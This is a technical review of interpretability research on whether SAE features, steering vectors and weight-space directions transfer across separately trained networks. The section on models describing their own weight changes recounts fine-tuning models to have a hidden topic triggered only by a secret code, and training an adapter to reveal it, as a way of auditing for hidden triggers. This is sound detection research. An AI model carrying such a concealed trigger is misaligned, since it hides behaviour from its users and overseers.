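- Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on vision models with their decoder directions frozen at random starting values. They still explained 82% and 86% of the variance at two layers, compared with about 90% for ordinary SAEs.
- *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that reconstruction in a small transformer stopped improving by epoch 20, while the match between decoders from different SAE seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, reaching only 0.73. The same delay occurred in Pythia models, including the 70-million-parameter one.
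- Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this explains another group's success in matching features between layers.

A simple check would be whether the matching features have the same index, such as feature 17 in both SAEs. Matching features would not be expected to share an index if the SAEs had started from different seeds. Retraining the SAEs from different seeds would be a more direct test. If the match then disappeared, the 0.9 figure would not be evidence of shared features, but the Procrustes result could still be correct because it uses only the activations.

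The recovery in explained variance is also easier to achieve than it seems. McCann fed the toy SAE random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The SAE explained 94% to 98% of their variance, although they contained no learned features. It explained only slightly more of the variance in another network's rotated activations. Explained variance therefore depends mainly on the directions in which activations vary most, and much less on whether the right features are active. A useful control would be to match the main axes of the two networks' activations in order of variance, without using paired inputs, and measure how much of the recovery remains.

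The feature correlations are more informative because they test each feature separately. In Pythia, they remain below 0.5 on average after rotation. In the toy networks, by comparison, an SAE's features correlate at 0.96 or more with themselves on the network the SAE was trained on. Rotation clearly helps, but it leaves a large difference in when individual features are active. Some of this difference may come from the SAE, because small alignment errors can change which features it activates.

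McCann's claim that the rotations are uniformly random is stronger than the claim that a rotation helps. One piece of evidence is the distance between R and the identity matrix I, given by

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2·tr R,

where d is the width of the residual stream. The trace of a uniformly random rotation is usually within two or three units of zero. McCann's typical distances for Pythia, 31.94 to 32.03, correspond to traces between about 2 and −1, as one would expect. For the toy networks with shared weights, distances of 9.4 to 10.7 correspond to traces between about 7 and 20, so those rotations are clearly not uniform. Even the fully independent toy networks gave traces of up to about 6. One possible reason is that they all receive the same fixed six-dimensional signal for token position.

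McCann also found no difference between the eigenvalues of the Pythia rotations and those of random ones. Neither the trace nor the eigenvalues can settle whether a rotation is random, because moving every coordinate along by one place isn't random but also gives a trace of zero and evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann does show that the Pythia rotations aren't close to any simple reordering of the coordinates. But in directions where activations hardly vary, noise determines the fitted rotation, which could make it look more random than the true relationship between the networks.

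### The seed of the network and the seed of the autoencoder

A comparison of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can vary two random seeds, the network's and the SAE's. Changing only the SAE's seed leaves the network's activations identical, so no rotation is needed to align them. The comparison then shows how much disagreement the interpretability method produces by itself.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same network can learn very different features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same network, with the same data in the same order, changing only the SAEs' starting weights. They matched the features in each pair twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features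 trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on Pythia-160M.

Training more SAEs reduced the number of unshared features only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each were still absent from the other eight. Some of these had clear, accurate explanations, so a single SAE can miss interpretable features. Larger SAEs shared fewer features, while longer training increased the overlap. SAEs that penalise total activation shared more features than those that keep only a fixed number of the strongest ones.

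Features that don't recur individually may still occupy the same region of activation space. Suppose the activations for some property spread over a plane. One SAE could describe the plane with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both can reproduce every point in the plane as a nonnegative combination of their directions, but the closest match between a direction from one SAE and a direction from the other has a cosine similarity of only 0.5.

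Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found this pattern in 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a close match, and unstable if at most 5% did. Together, the unstable features spanned a smaller subspace than the stable ones, and this subspace was similar across SAE seeds. Removing unstable features had much less effect on reconstruction and next-word prediction than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many. Automatic explanations often linked unstable features to fragments of words, and stable ones to phrases or broader groups of meanings.

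On average, a GPT-2 feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs, much higher than the other result of 30%. The SAEs had only 16,384 features, and the matching rule used only decoder directions, so the two results don't directly conflict.

Similar decoder directions still don't guarantee that two features have the same effect. Li tested this by removing a feature from a vision model's activations, separately removing its match from another SAE seed, and comparing the resulting changes in the model's output. If δ and δ' are the two changes, a pair passes when

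‖δ' − δ‖² ≤ 0.25·‖δ‖²,

summed over all the test images. A match that produces exactly half the original change just passes. Across three combinations of vision model, layer and SAE size, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when Li used SAEs with random decoder directions or shuffled the matches among trained features.

Li also copied each SAE, keeping the decoder directions but shuffling the encoder's weights between features. Every pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none passed. Comparing what the two features added to the activations predicted the outcome much better, with errors on at most 1.3% of pairs in the first set of test images.

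These results provide a baseline for comparing networks. If 40% of removals carry over between two SAE seeds on the same network, a similar figure between two networks would not be evidence that the networks differ. McCann's reconstruction test avoids this problem by applying one SAE to both networks, but its result then depends on what that SAE happened to learn.

### Moving a steering vector to another model

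If a rotation R maps A's activations exactly onto B's for the sentences used to build a steering vector (Z_B = Z_A·R), then multiplying the difference between average activations in A by R gives exactly the difference in B. A researcher who still had those sentences could calculate the same vector directly in B, so direct calculation is the natural baseline for any claim of transfer. Transfer would be more useful for directions that take a lot of computation to find, such as those learned through long training.

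Models from different families often have residual streams of different widths, so a square rotation matrix can't map one to the other. McCann reports that Chen and co-workers (2025) instead learned affine maps (a linear map plus a fixed shift) between language models of different sizes. They used these maps to transfer SAE weights from a small model to a larger one, which reduced the compute needed to train the larger model's SAE.

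Another approach is to describe a direction by its scores on a set of anchor inputs given to both models. For a column vector v_A in A, the scores are Z_A·v_A. One then looks for the direction v_B that minimises

‖Z_B·v_B − Z_A·v_A‖².

The two models can have different widths because only the scores have to match. But with 100 anchors and a stream of width 4,096, infinitely many choices of v_B would usually reproduce the scores exactly, even if B represented the concept quite differently. The scores therefore have to match on new inputs as well. A direction that predicts where a concept occurs may still fail to produce the behaviour when added to the activations, so steering has to be tested separately.

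### How much of the computation the networks share

A close match in activations shows that two networks hold similar information on the tested inputs, but not how their weights compute it. In toy networks with shared input and output weights, McCann examined both the activations and the weights, which allows a direct comparison.

The networks' predictions were almost identical, and a rotation brought explained variance close to its maximum. McCann then tried to align the weights using the symmetries described earlier, including a rotation of the residual stream, but the weights still differed by far more than McCann's threshold for a match. Part of this gap comes from the setup, because the frozen input and output weights were already identical and any rotation of the residual stream misaligns them.

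Another of McCann's tests depends much less on coordinates. McCann replaced the output of each attention head and each block of neurons with its average and recorded how much the loss rose. The effects in one network had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 with those in the other networks after alignment. Rotating or rescaling a network doesn't change the effect of removing a whole component, so either the search paired some heads incorrectly or the networks distribute computation differently across their components. With ten components in each network, one or two wrong pairs could lower the correlation considerably.

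A match on ordinary inputs also does not show which input features the networks would rely on for other inputs. As with transported updates, researchers would have to test the same fixed rotation on images that separate the candidate features, such as images of wheels without headlights.

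## Interpretability methods that read weights

Two networks can have closely matching activations even when their weights compute them differently, so some interpretability methods analyse the weights directly. These methods require directions in weight space to be meaningful within the network under study, but the directions need to transfer only when someone applies a finding from one network to another.

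### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of vectors, called parameter components, each meant to implement one mechanism. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). They imagine a network that has learned that the sky is blue, and argue that a single vector in parameter space stores this fact, even if its entries are spread over several layers. Changing the weights along this vector changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, while deleting the vector should have no effect on other inputs.

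They look for components that meet three requirements:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component involves few layers and has low rank. A matrix of rank one, the simplest kind, detects one input direction and writes to one output direction.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components and uses gradients to estimate how much each one contributes to the output on a given input. It keeps the k highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the output without the others. This recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks. But each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and the method worked only when settings such as k fell within a narrow range, which researchers would not normally know in advance.

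Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems in June 2025. Their version works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. There can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. Train small auxiliary networks to predict how important each subcomponent is on a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1.
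3. Multiply each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and train the weakened network to give the same output as the original.
4. Penalise high values of g, so that a subcomponent counts as important only if the output depends on it.

Random weakening is a stricter test than deleting all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so both would look unimportant. Weakening them by different random amounts changes the output, which shows that they matter.

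Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026). Besides weakening subcomponents at random, they searched for the combination of changes to unimportant subcomponents that did the most damage, and trained the decomposition to withstand it. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. The model needed an average of 205 subcomponents per token. The table shows its loss on new text.

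| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 |
| Unimportant subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Unimportant subcomponents deleted | 2.94 to 3.02, depending on the cutoff |

A loss of 2.94 is about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training, so the selected subcomponents leave out a good deal. The decomposition is also only partly robust to the search for damaging combinations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weakened and original models' predictions was 0.8 after 20 search steps but 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

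Many of the subcomponents still had roles people could understand, including some that spanned several attention heads. The team used them to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. Such an edit only requires the subcomponents to have a meaning in this one model.

### How a valid split can name the wrong feature

Even within one network, the three requirements don't guarantee that a component identifies the right input feature. In the earlier two-feature problem, x1 equals x2 in all the training data, and network A has weights (1, 0), so it uses only x1. One valid decomposition has the single component (1, 0). Another is

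(1, 0) = (0, 1) + (1, −1).

On the training input (1, 1), the component (0, 1) gives the right output by itself. The component (1, −1) contributes nothing, so it can be weakened by any amount. Both decompositions add up to A's weights, need one component per input, and use only rank-one components, but the second suggests that A relies on x2.

A researcher who obtained this second decomposition could wrongly conclude that A has the same mechanism as network B, whose weights are (0, 1). Testing the components on the input (1, 0) would reveal the error, because A outputs 1 while the component (0, 1) outputs 0. The training procedure might favour the correct decomposition in practice, but these criteria do not guarantee it when the features never appear separately in the data.

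### Changing the seed of the decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues varied the random seed of the decomposition to test whether their method finds the same subcomponents each time. This measures the method's consistency but gives no evidence about whether components transfer between independently trained networks.

For each subcomponent from one run, they found the most similar subcomponent from the other run, then averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs. As a baseline, they did the same with initialised but untrained decompositions. They also compared the method with transcoders, which imitate a block of neurons using a sum of a few learned directions. A standard transcoder imitates one layer's block, while each direction in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to several layers.

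| What was compared between seeds | Average best match | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Output directions of subcomponents | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Input directions of subcomponents | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 | – |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 | – |
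| Cross-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.61 | – |

The third row matters most for parameter-space directions, because the direction is the whole rank-one matrix. The cosine between two such matrices equals the cosine between their output directions times the cosine between their input directions. If both of those cosines are 0.5, the cosine between the matrices is 0.25.

An average of 0.28 is well above the untrained baseline, but it could mean either that about a quarter of the subcomponents recur almost exactly while the rest have no counterpart, or that nearly all of them have a weak match. The baseline is also easy to beat, because any two decompositions fitted to the same weight matrix will share some of its structure. A harder baseline would be a decomposition that adds up to the same weights but was trained with shuffled importance values.

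The team is unsure how much these figures matter. Networks seem to have many equally good solutions, so there may also be many equally good decompositions. The researchers argue that consistency between seeds is desirable, but that faithfulness to the network's mechanisms is probably closer to what interpreters want.

For example, a layer that passes two numbers through unchanged can be decomposed into one component for each number, or into one component for their sum and one for their difference. If only one number is ever nonzero at a time, each input needs one component under the first decomposition and two under the second, so minimality favours the first. If both numbers vary freely, almost every input needs two components under both decompositions, and the requirements favour neither.

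Either decomposition is adequate for studying this layer, which supports the team's argument, but the argument is much weaker for comparing networks. A researcher who got the first decomposition for A and the second for B would find no matching components, even if A and B were identical. As with sparse autoencoders, a comparison between networks needs to account for how much the method's decompositions of a single network differ. The components of separately trained networks would also have to be aligned before they are compared, using the same rules as any other direction.

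### Reading singular vectors in CLIP

Parameter decomposition needs a lot of training data to find its components, but the method in *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) analyzes CLIP's image encoder without any data. For each attention head, it multiplies the value and output matrices to get a single matrix that determines what information the head moves. A singular value decomposition then splits this matrix into rank-one parts, ordered by strength.

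Because a head's output contributes to the final image vector, each part's output direction can be projected into the space that images share with text. The method then describes the direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases with similar vectors. One direction was described by "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another by "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

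These descriptions were useful for editing the model. On Waterbirds, a test in which many birds appear against the wrong habitat, deleting the parts whose descriptions referred to backgrounds raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 47.9% to 70.6%. Deleting the same number at random instead lowered it to 45.1%.

Describing a CLIP model's weights with that model's own text encoder doesn't require directions to transfer between models. It might also help researchers compare separately trained CLIP models. If a direction in one model and a direction in another both match "red", a researcher can pair them without aligning any neurons. However, the matching phrases describe what an attention head outputs, and two heads that both output "car" may detect different parts of a car.

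Gentile and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP to recognise flowers, pets and birds. The main directions of each head hardly changed. They then decomposed the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning, and most of the resulting directions matched phrases related to the new task, such as "alpine flowers" or "english bulldog". They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features. The matching phrases alone don't show how much these weight changes contribute to the improvement on the new task.

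### Restoring and keeping the changed weights

In October 2026, Liao, Bao and Cao tested this in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*. They fine-tuned the last six layers of CLIP's image encoder on several tasks, then edited the weights in two ways. Reversion restores selected weights to their values before fine-tuning and keeps the other changes. Retention keeps only the selected changes and restores the other weights.

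They first applied these edits to all the changes in the value and output matrices (VO), which the descriptions are based on, and separately to the changes in the blocks of neurons (MLP). The last row of the table uses a smaller version of CLIP.

| Task | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning | Points lost by restoring VO | Gain kept by VO changes alone | Gain kept by MLP changes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
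| Financial charts | 13.6% and 98.5% | 0.0 | 81% | 99% |
| Flowers | 78.7% and 99.0% | 1.5 | 55% | 86% |
| Satellite images | 47.0% and 97.7% | 1.0 | 87% | 96% |
| Aircraft | 31.1% and 74.3% | 6.1 | 43% | 68% |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7% and 97.4% | 3.0 | 44% | 81% |

On the charts, the changes to the VO weights alone produced 81% of the improvement, yet restoring those weights made no difference to accuracy. Both results are possible because the VO and MLP changes can support the same answers. Suppose a classifier needs a score of at least 1 to answer correctly, and two changes each add 1. Removing either change leaves the answer correct because the other is enough by itself.

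When Liao and colleagues restored the VO weights, the classifier still became less confident, with the right answer's average lead over its nearest rival falling on every task (from 7.6 to 6.1 on the charts). They also kept random sets of changes with the same number of weights in each layer. These recovered less of the improvement in loss than the VO changes did, 56% against 75% on the charts and 28% against 50% on aircraft. The random sets did not have to match the VO changes in total size, so the VO changes may have done better partly because they were larger.

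The team then tested individual directions whose descriptions matched the task. Starting from the model that kept only the VO changes, they removed either these directions or random ones in the same heads. Removing the matching directions reduced performance more on every task. The extra loss was 74% of the original fine-tuning gain for satellite images, 37% for charts and 8% for flowers.

This supports the descriptions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning changes, because removing a direction also removes whatever the pretrained weights had along it. In the fully fine-tuned chart model, the weights along the selected directions were on average 28 times as large as the fine-tuning changes there.

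The descriptions also depend on the text used in training. In the chart experiment, 41 of the 96 heads had changes that matched financial phrases. When the team trained on the same images but replaced the financial captions with generic text, no head's change matched a financial phrase, although the training loss still fell from 0.53 to 0.04. So a matching phrase may reflect the caption paired with an image rather than what the network detects in it.

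If undoing a change harms network B but not network A, the change may still do the same thing in both, because A may have a second route to the answer that B lacks. Researchers testing transfer could better distinguish these cases by measuring what each change can do alone, as well as what happens without it.

### Models that describe their own weight changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models to describe how fine-tuning had changed them. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a base model, each with a different favourite topic that it mentioned only when the prompt began with a secret code. They then trained a low-rank adapter on 4,660 of these versions. With the adapter added, a fine-tuned model was supposed to name its hidden topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?"

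On the 100 remaining versions of Qwen3-4B, the answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Without the adapter, answers to the same question scored 1.21. The adapter also worked with a different kind of secret trigger, and it partly worked when fine-tuning had changed all the weights instead of adding a low-rank update.

The adapter is a parameter-space direction that Goel and colleagues add to many different models, so it has to transfer, but only among models fine-tuned from the same base. They trained a separate adapter for each of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested. A separately trained model would need either an aligned version of an existing adapter or a newly trained one.

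Even with a shared base, adapters did not work for every kind of question. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 at summarising the news stories a model had learned, compared with 4.22 for an adapter trained on that task. For every base model, adapters trained to report the secret code failed on all 100 test models.

Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter interprets the weight changes or the activations those changes produce. If it interprets the activations, it might work by making the model mention its hidden topic without the code, which would require little information about the weights.

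### Several valid explanations of one network

A network can have many explanations that meet the same standard. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections.

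Researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for each in the activations. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

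These counts overstate how much the explanations differ, because two circuits count as different even if one only adds an unnecessary connection to the other. But some of the explanations describe different algorithms. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number, consistent with the earlier evidence that more demanding tasks restrict the available solutions.

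Researchers can test whether different ways of searching a large network lead to the same circuit. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) did this for GPT-2 small, using the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Mahale combined published choices for the search method, the way of disabling components, the measure of success and other settings. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

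The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Almost half of the circuits (48%) placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and 44% in late layers. Part of this disagreement came from comparing circuits of different sizes. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs disagreed about the main layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches therefore found real structure, but another reasonable choice of settings could often change the conclusion.

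The study covers one small model and one task, and about half of the surviving circuits came from one of the four measures of success. The seeds determined which prompts were used, and changing them made almost no difference. All the disagreement arose within a single trained network, so if two analysts each studied a different GPT-2 model with their own settings, they could not attribute a mismatch in their results to the models. The earlier comparison of six GPT-2 models avoided this problem by applying the same test to all of them.

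### One network or a method of training

The best defence of these methods is that an explanation of one deployed network doesn't have to hold for others trained in the same way. Someone auditing a chatbot for a hidden trigger needs to know about that chatbot, and someone editing CLIP to ignore backgrounds needs the edit to work in that copy. Méloux and colleagues add that an explanation may not even need to be unique if the aim is to predict or control what a network does.

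The defence is sound when the claim is about a fixed set of weights and researchers test it on those weights. The test should cover the inputs the network will receive in use. If it leaves some out, two explanations that agree on the test data can still disagree on the missing inputs, as the two decompositions of A do on (1, 0), and then it matters which one is right.

The defence covers claims about one network, such as "this network adds numbers using waves". It does not cover claims about a task, such as "networks learn to add numbers using waves", or about a training method, such as "this training method stops classifiers from relying on backgrounds". Those broader claims need evidence from many independently trained networks. So does the conclusion that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing features, which Gentile and colleagues tested with three datasets and more than one fine-tuning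 method, but only one pretrained model.

A simple calculation shows roughly how many seeds such a claim needs. If a share q of all training runs lack some property, the chance that n independent runs all have it is (1 − q)^n. Even if 60% of runs lack the property, three out of three networks will still have it about 6% of the time (0.4³). At the usual 5% level, finding the property in ten out of ten networks rules out values of q above about 26%, and ruling out values above 5% takes 59 out of 59.

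Most groups can't afford to pretrain a large language model ten times, but they can still publish explanations of individual models if they limit their claims to those models. If a developer makes a new version of a model by fine-tuning the old one, many findings may carry over, though they need checking. If the developer trains the new version from scratch, the old findings are only hypotheses about it.

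### A procedure for testing transfer

Suppose a researcher has found a direction in network A that reduces its reliance on backgrounds and claims that the direction also works in other networks. The following steps test this claim:

1. Record what the networks share, including initial weights, pretrained checkpoints, frozen layers, training data and the starting values of any adapters.
2. Align the networks without using the effect of the direction. Fit the alignment on one set of inputs, check it on another, and then keep it fixed.
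3. Add the direction to A and its converted version to B, at a scale chosen in advance. Report the size of the effect in both networks, as well as the result of adding the direction to B without conversion.
4. Repeat the test with random directions that have the same size in each layer, and with directions from A for unrelated tasks. If an interpretability method produced the direction, run that method on A again with another seed to see how much its results vary within one network.
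5. Test both networks on inputs where the candidate features disagree, such as birds on unusual backgrounds. Measure what each network relies on before the change as well as after it.
6. Use at least three networks, and compare converting the direction from A to C through B with converting it directly. Use many more if the claim is about a task or a training method.
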